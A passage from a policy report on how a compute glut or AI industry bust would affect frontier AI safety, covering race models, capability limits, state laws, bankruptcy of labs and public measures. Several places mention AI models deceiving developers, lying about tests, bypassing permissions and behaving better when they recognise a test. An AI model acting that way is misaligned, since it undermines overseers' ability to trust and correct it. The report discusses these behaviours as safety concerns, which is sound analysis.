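They would not need a separate measure of performance, because the answer depends only on whether θβ is larger than α.

A lab could also ask how much safety compute it needs to keep the failure rate constant as its models grow. If a training run with 10 times the compute needs less than 10 times the safety compute, θ is below α / β and cheap compute should help. If it needs three times the safety compute, θ is about half of α / β. If it needs 100 times, θ is twice α / β, as in the example where θ is 2.

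Jensen and colleagues relied on two studies from 2021 and 2022 for the assumption that safety improves with scale in a regular way. In one, Anthropic researchers found that training for helpfulness and for harmlessness scaled similarly with model size. If that held for every kind of safety, cheaper compute might do little harm or even help. But the researchers measured whether small chatbots gave harmful answers. In 2026, researchers worry most about agents that deceive their developers or act without permission.

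OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1, which was more capable but less honest than its predecessor, fits a positive θ, but it is only one model. Labs' safety spending is also poor evidence, because a lab that doubles its safety budget may be doing so because safety has become harder or because the lab has become more careful. An estimate would have to include the resulting failure rate.

Rare disasters are the hardest to measure. If a model causes serious harm once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 test runs will usually find nothing. Researchers would have to measure smaller failures, such as lying about a test or bypassing a permission, and assume that serious ones change in the same way as models grow. If a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, researchers would underestimate θ. Labs have most of the data needed for such a study, including failures they don't publish.

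### Many weak rivals, two strong ones or one leader

Suppose a bust moves 500 units of compute from five developers to two, or to one. Bankruptcies and sales may not go that far, but the comparison helps separate the effects. The table uses the same values as before (α = β = 0.5, and a 90 percent chance of safety for a developer with 100 units) and keeps the split between safety and performance constant.

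| Who has the compute | Each developer safe, θ = 0.5 | All safe, θ = 0.5 | Each developer safe, θ = 2 | All safe, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 100 units | 90% | 59% | 90% | 59% |
| Two with 250 units | 92% | 84% | 85% | 72% |
| One with 500 units | 93% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

If any developer can cause a disaster, concentration makes the world safer at both values of θ, because there are fewer developers who could cause one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the columns for each developer apply, and concentration makes the outcome more dangerous at θ = 2, because larger developers build more powerful models that are harder to make safe.

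The table leaves out competitive pressure, which is mostly a reason to prefer fewer rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a single team has no reason to take any risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative danger for a lab to accept the delay. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, more of it goes to speed. Chips left over from a boom would be such a pool.

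A field of many weak developers may be less dangerous than these results suggest if most of them are not racing. A company that uses cheap chips to run a customer service model will not hurry just because OpenAI is ahead. Its model can still cause harm, but a model well behind the frontier can usually do less. Models of AI races apply best to developers with a realistic chance of being first.

Two strong developers are safer than five in most versions of the models, but they would still have good reasons to hurry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In its model, a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm advances beyond what safety research can handle. Even fast progress in safety research does not by itself rule out a race. Cheap compute for safety would help the two firms, but they would still be tempted to move faster.

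A single leader with a long lead faces the least pressure and does best in most of the comparisons. However, if that leader makes a mistake, no comparable rival can check its work or offer customers a safer product. Its lead may also be shorter than it looks, since Chinese developers would probably survive an American bust. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition also helps to prevent a concentration of power. The race models leave out this benefit because they include only the risk of disaster.

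Competition could affect safety even if most firms were not reckless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms investing heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### A proposal for shared limits

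On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that frontier labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. To pass each one, a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

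They want to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

There is no good evidence that money prompted the proposal, although OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months by then and a company that is losing customers might want its rivals to slow down. Altman had already called for shared standards at the UN Security Council in September, when OpenAI's sales were still growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he later took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September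 "at a real competitive cost", and that careful labs need shared rules so that others do not leave them behind.

The race models support that argument. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. If all three labs follow the pace that is best for them as a group, the race takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75 percent to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the probability only to 53.6 percent. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they suggest why limiting capability might reduce the risk more than requiring a safety budget.

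An effective limit would also change how cheap compute affects safety. In the example with θ = 2, a developer with 25 units for safety and 75 for performance became less safe when its compute doubled. If a limit kept its performance compute at 75 units and it used all 100 new units for safety, its chance of causing no disaster would rise from 90 to 95 percent. With performance fixed, more safety compute raises this chance at any value of θ. The developer might prefer to use the new chips to serve customers, but it would have a reason to use some for safety if it needed better safeguards to pass the next limit.

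If such a limit were set by perplexity, it would miss some gains in capability, since o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss, which determines perplexity. A lab at the limit could use cheap chips to do more reinforcement learning or to run many more copies of a model it already had.

Cheap chips would also make the limit easier to break in secret, because a lab would need less money for a hidden training run. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because their teams choose only once, while firms that interact repeatedly can slow down on condition that the others do, which works only if they can see what the others are doing. If some buyers of surplus chips stayed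 outside the agreement, the labs inside it would also have to decide how much of a lead they could safely give up to those buyers.

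## Laws and public measures that would matter in a bust

The labs have not yet agreed on any shared limits. If a bust came in 2027, three state laws would be the main American rules on frontier safety. Whether they still covered a struggling lab would depend on its revenue, how much compute it had used in training, and who bought its models.

### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws' definitions are nearly identical, based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an unofficial copy of the California law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), and a pre-signing version of the Illinois law (the Illinois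 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. These large developers must also publish summaries of those tests and regularly send the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally.

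| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| New filing when a model changes owner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

The last three rows apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but is not subject to these fines.

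None of the three laws sets a minimum for safety spending. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab short of money could therefore legally cut its testing this way. The fines are also small compared with the cost of delay. A $1 million fine is about a quarter of one percent of the $417 million in sales that the hypothetical lab loses for each month it holds back a model. New York's fines would originally have been ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

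### When a lab's revenue falls

OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, so it would have to fall by 99 percent, to about $500 million, before the company dropped below the revenue threshold. The threshold matters more for smaller and new labs.

Because the test is based on the preceding calendar year, a lab's status changes late. A lab that earned $600 million in 2027 and $200 million in 2028 would count as large until the end of 2028. From January 2029 it could drop its framework and its audits, perhaps just as it was running out of money. The delay also benefits new labs. One that earned nothing in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not count as large until 2029.

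New York's original law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It would therefore have applied even to a new lab with rich investors but no sales. But a spending test gets weaker as chips get cheaper. If chip rents fell to a fifth of their late-November level, $100 million would buy five times as much training.

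Lawmakers could close the gap by keeping a developer in the "large" category for several years after its revenue falls, or by adding a spending test to the revenue test. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

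Congress might override these state laws. According to Spencer Fane, two House members released a draft bill in June 2026 that has the same $500 million threshold and would ban state frontier safety laws for three years. The draft also includes independent verification, so large developers would still face outside checks.

### When training gets cheaper

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $205 million at late-November rents, based on the earlier estimate for the H100. If rents fell by 80 percent, the same run would cost $41 million, which many more companies could afford. Most newcomers would have less than $500 million in revenue, so the states would get basic reports from them but could not require a framework or an audit.

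Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, because they let developers train capable models with less compute. According to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that made only such models would not be a frontier developer, however capable the models were. Anthropic is covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its detailed duties apply only to its frontier models.

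Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also produce a capable model with little compute. National Law Review describes New York's law as covering distilled models, but the amended text contains no such clause. A lower compute threshold would cover more of these models, along with many harmless ones. Deciding coverage by testing what a model can do would be more accurate, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply.

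### When a lab sells its models

The three laws place most duties on whoever trained a model. Companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A company that bought a failed lab's model weights (the model's trained parameters) and ran them unchanged would therefore have no duty to keep the lab's safety framework, even if it had billions in revenue.

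The buyer's status would be less clear if it trained the model further. The 10^26-operation threshold counts the original training run and later changes, but the California and New York definitions also depend on how much compute the developer itself has used. A court might have to decide whether a buyer that added 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model had become a frontier developer.

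New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. The statement identifies the developer, its main owners and people the state can contact. It does not cover how the new owner will run the model. Large frontier developers must file it, so a small buyer could probably skip it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Selling an unreleased model may create a duty for the seller, though. All three laws define deployment as making a model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, which on a plain reading includes a sale. The lab would then have to publish a report on the model by the time of the sale, and a large lab would have to include a summary of its risk tests.

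A developer's duties also depend on the form of the sale. If a buyer takes over the whole company that trained the model, that company still exists and keeps its duties. Its new parent's revenue also counts towards the $500 million threshold. A lab with $100 million in revenue would become a large developer again if a hyperscaler bought its shares, but not if a small investment firm did.

### What bankruptcy law does with a lab's assets

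Courts have hardly begun to apply bankruptcy law to AI models. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that Builder.ai's bankruptcy case, filed in 2025, was mostly about alleged fraud. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general rules.

Model weights are usually protected as trade secrets, if at all. That protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep them secret. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that a company that has cut its security staff may struggle to prove it made such efforts. Lenders who hope to recover money by selling the weights therefore have a reason to keep paying for security, but no similar reason to pay for research on whether the model deceives people.

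Some labs build on models or data that they license from others. Federal law generally stops the holder of a non-exclusive licence from transferring it without the owner's consent, even in bankruptcy. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep such a licence for its own use. In Delaware and California, the company may need the owner's consent, while in Texas it can keep the licence if it doesn't plan to transfer it. Whether a small developer that relies on someone else's model survives bankruptcy might therefore depend on which state's courts hear the case.

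A court can let a buyer take assets free of most claims against the seller. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) explains that this protects the buyer from liability for what the seller did, but not for how the buyer later uses an acquired model. If the seller trained the model on pirated books, their authors might still sue the buyer for using it. The same reasoning suggests that a buyer could be liable for new harm from a dangerous model, so buyers have some reason to test a model before buying it.

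Lenders usually have a claim on chips, but contracts to rent chips can matter more to a lab. In bankruptcy, a lab that had agreed to pay $3 per GPU-hour for ten years could reject the contract and rent elsewhere for $1. The cloud company could claim damages, but it would have to share whatever money was left with other creditors. Bankruptcy could thus lower the lab's compute costs and put pressure on rivals still paying the old price.

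The best guide to how bankruptcy law treats user data is *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), an opinion by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri on the sale of a genetic-testing company with about 13 million customers. More than 30 states initially objected to the sale. The judge ruled that bankruptcy law does not generally override state limits on selling personal data. He reasoned that if it did, a bankrupt company could also ignore the laws on selling firearms or human organs.

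To decide which of the company's privacy promises counted, the judge looked to the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the filing, not to reassuring statements elsewhere on its website. When a sale would break such a policy, the court appoints an ombudsman to examine the sale, but the ombudsman cannot veto it.

The judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, which had agreed to extra privacy protections. If he had required each customer's consent, the buyer could have taken over the whole company through a reorganisation plan. The data would have stayed with the company, so the state limits on transfers would not have applied. The plan would have cost the company perhaps $20 million more and given customers fewer protections.

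If other courts follow this reasoning, a state could require anyone who buys frontier weights to adopt a safety framework, and the rule would still apply in bankruptcy. The rule would have to cover company takeovers as well as asset sales. It would also have to apply to solvent sellers, because bankruptcy law overrides rules that take property from a company for being insolvent. Bankruptcy law would probably override a law ordering failed labs to delete their weights.

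| What the lab has | If a buyer takes selected assets | If a buyer takes over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pass to the buyer | Stay in the company |
| Licences from others | Often need the owner's consent | May stay, depending on the court and the licence |
| User data | Passes, within privacy law | Stays, so limits on transfers may not apply |
| Claims over past harm | Mostly stay with the seller | The reorganisation plan settles them |
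| State safety duties | Depend on the buyer's own training and revenue | Continue while the company meets the tests |
| Voluntary safety promises | Bind the buyer only if it accepts them | Last until the managers change them |

A promise like OpenAI's to its Superalignment team is the weakest item on the list, because nobody outside the company had a contract that a court could enforce. But a sale gives creditors and state attorneys general a chance to bargain for new promises, as the privacy protections in the 23andMe case show. They would need safety terms ready, because auctions move quickly. The 23andMe auction began about seven weeks after the company asked the court to approve the bidding rules. Character.AI announced a winning bidder for its platform less than two months after it announced its bankruptcy.

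### Tracking chips as they change hands

A register of advanced chips would help governments see who ends up with surplus chips. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because it can be detected and measured, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make the chips. In a glut, the register's rules could require owners to report each large sale and lenders to report the chips they seize.

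The register could leave out most small owners, because they have too few chips to train a very large model quickly. By the earlier estimate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 H100s and almost eight years on 1,000. If registration cost $10 per chip (an illustrative figure), registering all 23.3 million chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2027 would cost about $233 million.

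A register of chip owners would miss rentals, which is how surplus chips mostly reach new users. Covering rentals would require cloud companies to report their large customers as well, which creates the risks to privacy and of concentrated power that the paper warns about. Regulators could use a register to decide where to look, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

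### Buying surplus compute for research

A government could use a glut to give safety researchers compute they could not otherwise afford. California's SB 53 provides for a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The group's plan is due by January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law doesn't mention a glut, but building the cluster would cost less during one.

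At the distressed price of $12,500 per chip in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would cost $125 million, compared with $625 million to buy and install them new. Running them would cost about $26 million a year. In a year, the cluster could give more than 800 research groups about 100,000 GPU-hours each, the amount that $300,000 would rent at $2.95 an hour.

If a state bought a cluster for safety research during a bust, probably few safety groups could use that much compute, and some would still lack staff or access to the newest models. Without rules about who gets the chips, much of the cluster could go to ordinary capability research. A legislature might also take two years to approve the money and buy the chips, which is half of a typical chip's time at the frontier. Renting would be quicker, and the state could stop when prices recovered. The purchase would be too small to prop up rental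 prices or bail out the builders.

### Permits for large training runs

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes capping the total compute developers may use for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy and trade permits, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer. As an illustration, if permits for 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a careful lab might pay $80 million for a run of that size and a careless one $150 million.

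A permit market would directly affect how far cheap chips lead to more capable models. If chip rents fell while labs' ambitions stayed high, more developers would bid for the same permits and push up their price. The savings on chips would then go to the government instead of into larger training runs. If ambitions collapsed too, permits would become cheap and the reward for safety would shrink. Christoph notes that prices in the European carbon market crashed in its early years because governments had issued too many permits.

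Developers would have to pay for independent evaluations, and governments for audits, though Christoph expects permit sales to raise money for this. He acknowledges that labs might split a training run into pieces to stay below the threshold. Better algorithms are a larger problem, since the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and companies that had already bought permits would oppose this.

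### Conditions on loan guarantees and rescues

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" for AI infrastructure. After heavy criticism, she said she had meant only that government should play its part in building industrial capacity. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

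Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares such support with American aid to railways in the 1860s. The government gave railway companies land and cheap 30-year loans, and in return got low rates for its own freight and passengers. It didn't secure similar rates for farmers, who might pay twice as much per ton for a short journey on a monopoly line as for a longer one where railways competed. Congress didn't set up a regulator until 1887. Brookings wants any public support for AI to require fair and open access to the infrastructure. A government could add safety conditions in the same way, such as outside audits or a minimum budget for testing.

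A guarantee gives the government a lot to bargain with. When CoreWeave's bonds paid about 11 percentage points more than safe debt, a full guarantee on $10 billion of such borrowing would have saved the borrower about $1.1 billion a year in interest. A borrower would accept safety conditions that cost much less than that. The risk to taxpayers would also be large. Those bonds implied a 60 percent chance of default over five years. If 40 percent of the debt were recovered after a default, the expected loss would be about $3.6 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because bond prices overstate the chance of default.

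The best objection to guarantees is that they would make overbuilding worse, because lenders would no longer care whether anyone needed the chips. The money might also go to neoclouds instead of labs. A safety condition on a neocloud would have to work through its customers, for instance by letting it rent large clusters only to developers that accept audits. The government would get better terms in a hurried rescue if it had drafted them beforehand.

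### Bonds and insurance

A bond or compulsory insurance would make a developer set money aside to cover harm it causes, while it still has the funds. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes compulsory liability insurance and damages that would make developers pay for risks too large to insure. Oil producers in Texas became much safer after a similar requirement took effect.

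Suppose a lab worth $2 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The owners can lose only the $2 billion, so halving the risk is worth $1 million a year to them. If they had to insure the full $50 billion at a fair price, halving the risk would save them $25 million a year in premiums.

Posting a bond costs a lab less during a boom than in a bust. If a lab can raise money at 8 percent and its $1 billion deposit earns 4 percent, the bond costs it $40 million a year. At the 16 percent that CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October, the deposit would cost $120 million a year, and demanding it could push a weak lab into the bankruptcy it was meant to prepare for.

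Nobody can yet price the worst AI risks well, so insurers might refuse to cover them or charge so much that only the largest labs could continue. A smaller bond for winding up a lab would avoid much of this problem, because those costs are easier to estimate. The bond could fund guarding the weights, deleting user data and monitoring models still in use until a buyer took over. US nuclear plant owners already have to set aside money to close their reactors. If guarding and monitoring a failed lab's models cost $30 million a year, a bond covering two years would be $60 million, which a lab that spends billions on compute could easily afford in good times.

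### Tax credits for safety work

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that governments should reward safety work as well as punish failures. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, whose tax credit led drug companies to develop hundreds of treatments for rare diseases. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a similar credit for AI safety research and incentives for customers who choose secure products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

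If labs spent $2 billion a year on qualifying work, a 25 percent tax credit would cost the government $500 million. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that their tax credit changed what they spent it on. In a bust, however, the labs would be short of money. An ordinary credit only reduces a company's tax bill, and a lab that makes losses may not have one. The credit would help Google and Microsoft most, while the labs most likely to cut safety work would get nothing until they made a profit. The government could fix this by paying the credit in cash.

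Officials would also have to distinguish safety research from ordinary product development, which is hard because better models often score higher on safety tests anyway. Arbel proposes audits and thinks labs have little reason to cheat for a modest subsidy. That reasoning is less convincing for a lab that can barely pay its staff, especially if the credit comes in cash.

Arbel's tax credit for customers would help even a lab that pays no tax. A business might get a credit worth 10 percent of what it spends on certified AI, so a lab with good safeguards could win customers without lowering its prices. But if everything OpenAI and Anthropic sold in late 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost roughly $12 billion a year. The government would also need reliable tests for problems customers don't notice, such as a model that deceives its developers, and researchers are still developing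 those tests.
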